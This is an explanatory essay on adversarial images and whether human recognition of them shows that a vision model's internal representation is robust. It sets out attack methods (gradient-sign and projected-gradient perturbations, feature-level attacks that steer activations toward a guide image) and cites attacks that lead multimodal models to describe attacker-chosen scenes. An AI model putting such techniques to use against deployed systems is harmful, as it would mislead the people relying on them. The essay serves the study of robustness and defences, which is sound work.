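# Does it show that a model's internal representation is robust when people can recognise adversarial images?

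## Adversarial images and three things people may recognise in them

An adversarial image is an image that someone has altered, or built by optimisation, so that a computer vision model gives an answer people would call wrong. Usually the alteration is too slight for people to notice. For example, a model may label a picture a gibbon when people still see a panda. Researchers have studied such images since 2013, partly for security, because face recognition and driverless cars depend on vision models, and partly because the images raise doubts about what a model has learned when it does well on ordinary photographs.

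People can often recognise something in an adversarial image. It is usually the object in the original photograph, but with some models and attacks it is the object named in the model's output after the change. A model's internal representation is the pattern of activations by which it encodes an image at a given layer. Whether either kind of recognition suggests that this representation is robust depends on exactly what people recognise and how the image was made.

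### From pixels to a label

To a classifier, a photograph is a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), which makes 150,528 values. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network then passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, sums the products and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The results are that layer's activations, and the next layer takes them as its input. In the standard set-up, which Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) describe in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, the last layer produces one score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

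$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_c \exp(z_c)}$$

The class with the highest probability is the model's label.

Training sets a model's weights $\theta$ by reducing a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is small when the model gives the correct label $y$ for an image $x$ a high probability and large when it does not. The gradient of the loss shows how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and the training program uses it to repeatedly shift all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. As the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains, an attacker can instead take the gradient with respect to the pixels to find which ones to lighten and which to darken to raise the loss.

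### The attack

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that would make a classifier $f$ give an image $x$ a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

They took photographs that AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, classified correctly, and made changes that are hard to see but led it to classify each one as an "ostrich". A fair share of their adversarial images also fooled networks trained on entirely separate data, so one unlucky training run was not to blame. Their test on handwritten digits shows how differently the network and people read the same images. The network still classified about half the digits correctly under random noise strong enough to make them hardly readable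 to people, but adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Every pixel value moves by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The panda example comes from this paper, which used GoogLeNet and an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the picture, reports that the network classified the image as "panda" with 57.7% confidence before the change and as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after it, with no visible difference between the two images.

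Goodfellow and colleagues traced the effect to simple addition. Suppose a unit sums 150,528 inputs, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.01, and the attacker may move each input by 0.03. If every move has the same sign as its weight, the sum rises by about 45. If the signs are random, the moves mostly cancel and the sum typically shifts by about 0.1. Changes that are negligible at any one pixel can therefore add up to a very large change in the unit's sum if an attacker chooses their directions. This explains why small perturbations can do damage, but not what they act on. A rival view holds that they alter non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class in real data but that people don't use.

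### The budget

Later work mostly fixes the size of the change in advance and asks how much harm an attacker can do within it. In that form the attack is a maximisation:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The subscript $p$ indicates which norm measures the change. The max norm, $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any single value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to all of them.

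The most common budget in this field is ε = 8/255 under the max norm. It lets each colour value change by at most 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range, so a value of 100 can end up anywhere between 92 and 108. Every value in the image can change by the full 8 steps at once.

Norms are easy to compute, but they are a rough guide to what a picture shows. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared distances between handwritten digits. By the $\ell_2$ norm, the closest pair of different digits was a 4 and a 9, 2.83 apart, while random noise moved a 4 by 4.8 and left it recognisable as a 4. By the max norm, the noise moved the 4 by 0.3, while different digits were at least 0.76 apart. This more sensible ordering is a good part of the max norm's appeal for work on images, although the norm is not guaranteed to order every pair of pictures as a person would.

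### Training against the attack

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacked images with their original labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version with the one-step attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

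The inner maximisation represents an attacker looking for the worst allowed change to each image, and the outer minimisation represents a developer looking for weights that keep the average loss over the data $\mathcal{D}$ low despite those changes. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. This attack starts from a random point within the budget, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves any pixel value outside the budget back within it, and repeats.

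They tested the result on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget that let an attack change each pixel's colour values by at most 8 out of 255. The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% under the one-step attack, and 45.8% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Robust accuracy is the share of images a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. It is an upper bound because a better attack might lower it, as the 20-step attack did here.

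Nine years later, robust accuracy is higher, but attacks still succeed. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined 186 adversarially trained models from the public leaderboard RobustBench, the newest of them from 2024. The best robust accuracy was 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, it was 62.12% at half that budget. The same ImageNet model classifies 78.80% of unaltered images correctly, so changes of at most four steps per colour value lowered its accuracy by almost 17 points. Most deployed systems have had no adversarial training. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report that images altered by at most 16/255 led GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to describe a scene of the attacker's choosing in 97%, 85% and 70% of trials, with weaker results at smaller budgets.

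### A stable answer and a stable representation

Robust accuracy is based on the labels a model outputs. A model's output is robust for a given image and budget if no allowed change to the image alters its label. This definition doesn't cover the activations that produce the label, and people can mean two things when they call those robust.

Calling a representation robust can mean that its activations change little when the pixels change little. If $\phi(x)$ stands for the activations of some layer, then $\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\|$ stays small for every allowed $\delta$. We can measure this without asking anyone what the picture shows, but the condition is too easy to satisfy, because a layer that produced identical activations for every image would meet it and be useless. A stricter sense is that the activations change only when the content of the image changes. This is closer to what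 people have in mind when they hope a model has grasped what a panda is, but it requires an independent standard of content, which for photographs is what people see.

The model's label gives only partial information about how its activations have changed. Since the model computes the label from the activations, a changed label shows that they have crossed a boundary between classes, but they may have moved only slightly if they were already close to it. If the label stays the same, the activations may still have moved a long way within the region for that class, and another program that uses them for a different purpose could make serious errors.

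Many systems now work like that. CLIP, an image encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, supplies activations to many other programs. One of them is LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. It fails almost completely at 8/255 when it uses the original CLIP encoder, according to *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026). CLIP's activations respond so readily to perturbations people often cannot see that *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) proposes using them to detect attacked images. Ordinary editing can also disturb activations, without any attacker. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the final activations of six models from OpenAI and Meta under nine kinds of edit, such as JPEG compression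 and changes of brightness, and found the models generally non-robust. The models' robustness scores also predicted how much accuracy fell in programs built on them.

So a robust output is weak evidence of a robust representation, and neither shows whether a model sorts images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) argue that this needs a separate test because adversarial training only makes labels stable close to natural images.

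### Where people come in

The attack formula finds an image with a high loss relative to $y$, the label of the original picture, without testing whether the classifier has made a mistake. People have to judge whether the altered picture still deserves that label. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that a program can search for inputs that raise the loss, but only a person can see that the result looks normal. The need for this judgement is obvious when the attacker is allowed large changes. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into uniform grey. Every classifier would then be counted as failing, and so would every person.

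Goodfellow does not want the definition of an adversarial image to depend on human perception. He calls an image adversarial if an attacker has designed it to cause a mistake, meaning a departure from correct behaviour. People make such mistakes too, as optical illusions show. But he grants that human labels may be the best available approximation to what a picture truly shows. Benchmarks don't collect human labels for the attacked images. The evaluator copies the label from the unaltered photograph and relies on the budget being small enough to keep the class the same. So in practice, a changed answer counts as an error only if people would keep the old label.

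People may recognise the original class in an adversarial image, which is what the image showed before the attacker altered it. In the standard example, people still see a panda in an image that the model labels "gibbon". The image is called adversarial only if people can still recognise the panda, and they would see the same panda whichever model the attacker had targeted.

People may instead name the assigned class, the label that the model gives to the altered image. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained digit classifier with large $\ell_2$ budgets, and some of the changes erased part of a digit. For example, a 9 lost part of its loop and looked like a 4 or a 7. A person who reads it as a 4 agrees with a model that labels it "4", so it is doubtful that the model made an error. Here the outcome does depend on the model, because an attack on an ordinary classifier tends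 to produce what looks like faint static.

In the remaining case, which involves no wrong label, someone takes a photograph of, say, a dog and records the activations it produces at one layer of a model. They then adjust a patch of random noise until it produces nearly the same activations at that layer, so the model processes the two images almost identically from there onward. The synthetic image, called a model metamer, is then shown to people who have not seen the photograph. They may recognise a dog, or they may see only coloured noise. If they see only noise, the layer responds alike to two images that have nothing in common to a human viewer.

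## The view that correct human answers show the content is intact

When people correctly name the panda in an image that a model labels "gibbon", it is natural to suppose that the panda is still somewhere in the model too, behind the wrong answer. The reasoning has four steps:

1. People still name the original class when they look at the altered image.
2. So the content that identifies the class survives in the image.
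3. So a model that has learned to extract this content still holds it somewhere in its activations.
4. So the fault lies in the final readout, the step that turns activations into a label, and the representation is sound.

The best argument for taking step 4 seriously comes from psychology. Cognitive scientists distinguish a system's competence (what it knows) from its performance (what it does when prompted to use that knowledge). Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on something. They know that things fall, but their poor motor control hides it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should make the same allowance for machines. A network may give a strange label because of the conditions under which it has to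 answer. An ImageNet classifier, for example, has to pick one of its fixed labels and cannot reply "none of these".

But Firestone also uses the distinction to identify failures that can't be excused this way. Nine networks trained to judge whether two shapes were the same or different stayed at or near chance, and he takes this as a real gap in competence. So the distinction makes step 4 possible, but only measurement can show whether step 4 is true of adversarial images.

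### What the human answers are worth

Step 1 is mostly true, although Firestone notes that some perturbations change people's answers when they see an image only briefly. It is also partly true by construction, because researchers choose the limit on perturbation size with this in mind. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) repeats a complaint that if this were built into the definition, nobody could make an adversarial image for people, because any change in a person's answer would count as a change in the picture.

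A likelihood ratio measures how far a finding should change anyone's mind. It is the probability of the finding if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people name the original class in 95% of attacked images. They look at the picture and never at the model, so the figure is the same whether or not the model's representation is robust:

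$$\frac{P(\text{people name the original class} \mid \text{robust})}{P(\text{people name the original class} \mid \text{not robust})} = \frac{0.95}{0.95} = 1$$

Someone who gave the representation a 20% chance of being robust before hearing about the human answers should still give it 20% afterwards.

The model's own answers do change the odds that its representation is robust. Suppose also, again with invented figures, that a model with a robust representation mislabels 30% of attacked images, that a model without one mislabels 90%, and that the model's errors are unrelated to people's.

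| Outcome for one attacked image | Probability if robust | Probability if not robust | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People name the original class | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| People name it and so does the model | 66.5% | 9.5% | 7 |
| People name it and the model does not | 28.5% | 85.5% | 1/3 |

The human 95% appears on both sides of every ratio, so it cancels. The last row describes a successful adversarial image, which is three times as likely if the representation is not robust. Starting from even odds, one such image lowers the chance that the representation is robust to 25%.

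People's answers still matter. If an attack had ruined the picture for everyone, models with and without robust representations would both fail, so the failure wouldn't help us tell them apart. When people can still recognise the picture, the model's failure is evidence against robustness.

The assumption that people recognise adversarial images equally well whichever model was attacked is only roughly right. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three members of the research team classified the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their own robust model under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Assuming people would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, as the model did, their accuracy on all 10,000 is about 90%, which implies only about 64% on the 2,629. That was 25% lower than their accuracy on the same images before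 the attack, and the team classed 727 of the images as invalid. Attacks on a robust model seem to make images harder for people to recognise too. If attacks on standard models do this less, the true ratio in the first row is slightly below 1, and correct human answers are weak evidence *against* robustness.

None of this helps us choose between step 4 and its rival. People will say "panda" and the model will output "gibbon" whether the representation is intact and the readout faulty or the representation itself is disturbed, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is again about 1. Telling them apart requires looking at the activations.

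### Reading the class from the middle of the network

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, did this layer by layer. They took ResNet152, a deep image network trained on ImageNet, adapted it to the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and attached a linear probe to each layer. A linear probe is a small separate classifier. It predicts the class from one layer's activations $h_l(x)$ using a single set of weights,

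$$z_l = W_l\, h_l(x) + b_l,$$

and only $W_l$ and $b_l$ change during its training, while the network itself stays fixed. They then attacked the full classifier with a budget of 8/255 and ran 128 attacked images past all the probes.

On unaltered images, the probes' accuracy rose from layer to layer. On attacked images, it was only slightly lower except in the very last layers, which were also the only layers where the probability of the attacker's chosen class rose. When an attack led the classifier to label a dog as a car, the activations in the middle of the network remained mostly dog-like. This is the best evidence for step 3, and it is better than arguing from people's ability to recognise the picture, because it comes from the model.

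How much a positive probe result proves depends partly on the probe. Whether a layer keeps information about an image is a weak test, because the raw pixels keep all of it. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images*, note that the early layers of image networks are largely invertible, meaning that a program can rebuild the picture from their activations, even though adversarial noise can make the same networks' representations unstable. A linear probe is a stricter test, since it has to find the class with one weighted sum per class. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a dispute over how strong a probe should be. Some researchers want the weakest possible probe, so that its success is due to the representation, while others want the strongest, because a weak probe underestimates what is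 there. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used a weak probe, so their positive result is hard to attribute to the probe itself.

The inference from this result to step 4 has a more serious problem. The later layers compute the wrong label from the same activations in which the probe finds a dog. The attack must therefore have already changed those activations in a way that affects the later layers, even though it hardly changed the probe's weighted sums. So the middle layers contain both information the probe can use to identify the dog and the change that leads to the wrong label.

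### Comparing the network with the visual cortex

Two brain-imaging studies looked for the same thing by another method and added people to the comparison. Both used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and representational similarity analysis. A network layer has thousands of artificial neurons and a brain scan has thousands of measurement points, and nobody knows which neurons should correspond to which points. The analysis avoids this problem by comparing relations between images. For every pair of images, the researcher measures how differently a layer responds to the two, often as 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns of activity. The results, which cover 780 pairs for 40 images, fill a square table called a dissimilarity matrix. The researcher then builds the same kind of table for a brain area, or for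 altered versions of the images, and correlates the two tables. The correlation is high when the same pairs are close together in both tables, such as two dogs, and the same pairs are far apart, such as a dog and a car.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*, scanned the brains of three people, including one author, as they viewed 120 images. These were 40 photographs that AlexNet classified with over 99% confidence, a perturbed version of each that AlexNet misclassified, and 40 synthetic images that look like noise to people but that AlexNet assigned to the same classes as the photographs. In all three people and all five visual areas examined, the pattern of brain responses to the perturbed photographs was closer to the pattern for the originals than the pattern for the noise images was,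 which matches what people see.

AlexNet labels the noise images correctly and the perturbed photographs incorrectly, the opposite of the human pattern. In its first seven layers, however, the perturbed photographs were more similar to the originals than the noise images were. The perturbed photographs became less similar from layer to layer and the noise images became more similar, but the order reversed only at the eighth layer, the output. Zhang and colleagues also trained 120 statistical models to predict brain responses to ordinary photographs from AlexNet's activations. Of these, 113 made better-than-chance predictions for the perturbed photographs, while nearly all failed on the noise images.

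AlexNet's activations for a perturbed photograph still resemble those for the original, and still help to predict how a human brain responds, right up to the readout, as someone who holds that the content is intact would hope. But the comparison shows only that a perturbed dog stays at least as close to the original as a patch of noise does, which is a low standard, and the similarity fell from layer to layer. A dissimilarity matrix also misses any shift that changes the activations for all the images in the same way. The human half of the study adds less than it may seem to, because a photograph with slight noise on it looks like the original. Zhang and colleagues rejected a subtler set of perturbations for the scanner because showing those images would have amounted to showing the same pictures twice.

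The other study gives less support to step 4. Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, scanned 14 people as they looked at 48 images, 12 each of human faces, animal faces, natural objects and artificial objects. Everyone saw the images unaltered, with random noise, and altered by two attacks designed to make VGG19, another ImageNet network, label them "gibbon". Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, and people pressed a button if it and the previous image were both animate or both inanimate. They were right 97.5% of the time on unaltered images, 97.7% and 96.6% under the two attacks, and 99.2% with random noise. These rates did not differ significantly.

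This is a lenient test of whether people still see the original class. Half the pictures were faces, and a person who mistook a face for a gibbon would still have correctly answered "animate".

Han and colleagues found that the attacks strongly disrupted the last three layers of VGG19, while random noise had a weaker effect spread over the whole network. Only the last of those layers produces the label, and the two before it are part of the representation by any ordinary definition, so in VGG19 the damage began before the readout. The brain data are harder to interpret. Brain patterns for the attacked images correlated significantly with VGG19's patterns for unaltered images, but brain patterns for the unaltered images did not, the reverse of what one would expect. Han and colleagues suggest that early visual areas may register adversarial noise and that a later stage corrects for it. Since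 the fMRI signal was weak and the correlations were small, this is a hypothesis for a larger study to test.

### Attacks aimed at the representation

All the attacks described so far aimed at the label. An attacker who only wants a wrong label has no reason to disturb the middle layers more than that requires, so finding them mostly undisturbed doesn't show that they resist attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed separate attacks, again at 8/255, to fool the probes at chosen depths from the first layer to the last. Every time, accuracy fell to zero at the layer under attack. Attacks on early layers mostly left the middle and late ones intact, and attacks on middle and late layers were similarly local. So the original class survives only in layers that the attack did not target. They used this independence to build a defence that combines the layers' predictions by voting, and reported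 about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-examined that claim.

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, had already shown how far an attack on a single layer can go. They took a source photograph $x_s$ and an unrelated guide photograph $x_g$, and searched for an image close to the source in pixels but close to the guide in its activations $\phi_k$ at layer $k$:

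$$\min_x \|\phi_k(x) - \phi_k(x_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_s\|_\infty < \varepsilon$$

The formula contains no class label. With ε at 10/255, people see the source photograph and no trace of the guide. The search targeted the second-to-last layer in a test of 100 random source-guide pairs on CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The network never assigned the altered image to the source's class, and in 95 cases it assigned it to the guide's class.

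The activations also resembled the guide's. In 71% of cases, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images of the guide's class. By two further measures, the altered image's activations were typical of natural images in that neighbourhood. A better readout would help little here, because it would have to give different answers for such similar activations depending on whether they came from the guide or the altered source. The lower layers still kept more of the source, however. When Sabour and colleagues rebuilt pictures from the activations, those from lower layers looked more like the source and those from higher layers looked more like the guide.

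If damage to one layer tends to spare the others, perhaps the content always survives somewhere useful. In *FDA*, Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019) tested this by attacking every layer at once. At each non-linear step in the network, their attack weakens the activations that were above average for the unaltered image and strengthens those that were below. They compared this attack with ordinary attacks on the label by using feature inversion, which rebuilds a picture from a layer's activations. After an ordinary attack, the rebuilt picture looked much like the one from the unaltered photograph, as the view predicts, but after the attack on every layer, the photograph was no longer recognisable in pictures rebuilt from the later layers.

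They also measured the effect on Show-and-Tell, a program that writes captions using activations from Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier. Show-and-Tell's developers had trained their copy of Inception-V3 further for captioning, but the attacks used only the original, with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps each. CIDEr, a score of how well a caption agrees with captions written by people, was 103 for unaltered photographs. Attacks on the label reduced it to between 47 and 49, so about half of the useful content was gone even though these attacks weren't aimed at removing it. The attack on every layer reduced it to 4.9, close to the 2.8 the program scored on pure white noise.

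Attacks on the label also disturb the late layers more than step 4 allows. In ResNet152, Ganeshan and colleagues found that these attacks turned the activations just before the readout away from their original direction by a cosine distance of 0.37 to 0.60, where 0 means the same direction and 1 a right angle. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, found that most adversarial images were closer than normal to real images of the target class in the last convolutional layer, and many were unusually far from their original class. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) provides some evidence about the cause. It reports that in image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output, overlap between the directions representing different classes predicts the pattern of an attack.

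Step 2 still holds, because the content is still in the picture and people's answers are good evidence of that. Step 3 holds in a weaker form. If the attack aimed only at the label, the original class usually remains readable in layers some way below the output. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest treating a disagreement between the middle layers and the final label as a warning that someone has tampered with the image. Step 4 fails, because an attacker who aims at the representation can change it while people still see the same picture. The warning system has the same weakness, since an attacker who knows which layer it reads can attack that layer too.

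## The view that perturbations exploit features people do not use

If an attacker can change a model's activations while people still see the same picture, the model must use something in the picture that people don't. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that what the model uses is often real evidence about the class. Photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the class, and ordinary training leads a model to use any pattern that does so. An attacker changes the faint patterns because a small perturbation is enough to reverse them. On this view, the perturbation in the panda picture replaces some of the evidence for "panda" with evidence for "gibbon", in a form people can't see.

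### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues start with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They shift and scale each feature so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho,$$

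where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. Such a feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still points the right way on average after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\text{allowed } \delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust, because an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

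A made-up example shows how a feature can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose a program tells dogs ($+1$) from cats ($-1$) using two independent measurements, one of the animal's outline and one of a faint texture in its fur. Each measurement follows a bell curve within each class, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.2.

| | Outline | Faint texture |
|---|---|---|
| Average for dogs and for cats | +1 and −1 | +0.1 and −0.1 |
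| Standard deviation within a class | 1 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy when used alone | 84% | 98% |
| Usefulness, $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)]$ | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness under the worst allowed change | 0.57 | −0.89 |

The texture is a better guide to the class than the outline, but the attacker can reverse it because 0.2 is twice its average value. The most accurate way to combine the measurements is to weight each by its average divided by its variance, which gives the outline a weight of 1 and the texture a weight of 40. An average dog then scores $1 + 40 \times 0.1 = 5$. If the attacker lowers the texture by 0.2, the score becomes $1 - 40 \times 0.1 = -3$ and the program answers "cat". The outline hasn't changed, so a person who goes by it still sees a dog.

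A program that used only the outline would mostly resist this attack, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures would be 84% instead of about 99%. Ordinary training optimises only for accuracy on unaltered pictures, so it would not favour such a program. Adversarial training accepts lower accuracy in exchange for resistance to the attack. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, in a two-class problem of this type, it makes the model treat the faint measurement as more variable than it is and so give it less weight.

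### Learning from labels that look wrong

The definitions don't show that real photographs contain useful non-robust features. For that, Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes:

1. They trained a standard model on ordinary images.
2. For each training image $x$, they chose a target class $t$ and searched within a small budget for an altered image that the model would assign to $t$: $x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} L(x', t)$.
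3. They gave the altered image the label $t$.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on the altered images and their new labels.
5. They tested the new model on unaltered images with the correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary pictures with the wrong labels. If the perturbations were only quirks of the first model, the new model would learn those quirks and do no better than chance on real photographs. It did much better:

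| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on the reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-target result is more striking than a comparison with chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, suggests. A fixed rule might label every dog in the training set "frog". A model that learned from the visible shapes would then classify every dog in the test set as a frog, and would score close to zero. The new model was right 43.7% of the time, so it must often have relied on the invisible patterns, even though the visible shapes also predicted the training labels.

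The fixed rule also addresses an objection that Gabriel Goh raised in a published exchange about the paper. An attack towards "dog" may add faint dog-like features that people could see if the features were magnified. When the labels are random, nothing else visible predicts them, so a model could learn from these faint features. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that this can happen with random targets. They pointed out that with fixed targets, the visible content predicts the wrong class too strongly for faint features to reverse it. The 43.7% result is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% result.

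Non-robust features would also explain Szegedy and colleagues' finding that adversarial images made for one network often fool others. Networks that learn from similar data pick up similar features, so a perturbation that reverses a feature in one tends to reverse it in the others. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial images most often fooled the kinds that had learned most from the altered images.

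### Why recognition cannot vouch for the model

In this experiment, Ilyas and colleagues take people's ability to recognise an altered image as a sign that its robust features still point to its original class. This premise is fair, but it doesn't show how much the model relies on those features. In the dog-and-cat example, a person's answer depends on the outline, while texture contributes four of the five points in the model's score for an average dog.

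Someone who checked the relabelled training set by eye would reject nearly every label, yet a model trained on it classifies most of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. So a model can do well on photographs that people also find easy without using the features people use. The third step of the argument that the content is intact assumes that a successful model has learned to extract the content people recognise. This result weakens that step, because such a model may have learned to extract only some of that content and to use other evidence in place of the rest.

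The view is compatible with Fort and Lakshminarayanan's finding that the original class can still be read from the middle layers of an attacked network. A standard model can encode both outline and texture, so an attack that reverses the texture leaves the outline, which a probe can still detect. The later layers then give the wrong label because they combine this evidence as they were trained to, and the attacker has changed part of it.

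Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, an explanation of its decisions that makes sense to people will leave out part of what the model used.

### Adversarial images that are only bugs

The relabelling experiment shows only that some perturbations carry useful features. In the same exchange, Preetum Nakkiran described adversarial images designed to fool one network but not others trained in the same way. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. New models trained on ordinary adversarial images with their target labels correctly classified 62.0% of unaltered photographs when the targets were random and 33.4% when they were fixed. With Nakkiran's type of image, the figures were 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would achieve.

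Another model could learn almost nothing about real photographs from those perturbations. The perturbations exploited bugs, meaning blind spots specific to one network's weights. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to deny that such images exist. They claimed that fixing every bug would not end the problem, because attackers could still reverse useful features.

The share of the problem due to bugs depends on the perturbation budget. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs. They scored each successful adversarial image by how far its perturbation moved this average, relative to the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the perturbation hardly affects the copies, which suggests a bug, while a score near 1 means it affects them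 about as much as swapping in a real image of the other class.

| Perturbation budget | Share of successful attacks on a standard model that score below 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

So at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, bugs account for almost none of the successful attacks on this standard model. But the score counts any weakness that all the copies share as a feature of the data, even though it could also come from their shared architecture.

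Bugs and features also respond to different remedies, which is a good reason to distinguish them. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It removed many of the bugs, reducing the share of low-scoring attacks at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But it left the non-robust features as fragile as before. The average change needed to alter the features that the copies share stayed at about 3/255, compared with about 13/255 for an adversarially trained network.

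### Features that depend on the way of training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept that non-robust features help a model learn from labels, but doubt that this makes them useful in any deeper sense. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in the training images of one class. A model will learn to use the pattern because it predicts the label, even though the pattern is unrelated to what the images show.

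Li and colleagues reasoned that a real feature should also help models that learn without labels, and tested this with three such methods. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar activations to differently cropped and coloured versions of one picture. In masked image modelling it fills in missing patches, and in diffusion training it removes added noise. They built two sets of CIFAR-10 images, one keeping only the features a robust model uses and the other only those a standard model uses. They trained networks on each set, added a linear classifier, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with natural images. The lowest ratio across the three methods and ordinary supervised training was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Under supervised training alone, the figures from Ilyas and colleagues had been nearly equal, at 0.854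 and 0.823.

Adversarial images also transferred well between different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

Part of this dispute is about the word "useful". Ilyas and colleagues count a feature as useful if it correlates with the label, and a faint texture can do that even if learning it would not help a network trained without labels. The result shows that non-robust features depend on the training task as well as on the photographs. But people's ability to recognise the images is still not evidence of a robust representation, because a classifier trained on labels uses these features and people can't see them.

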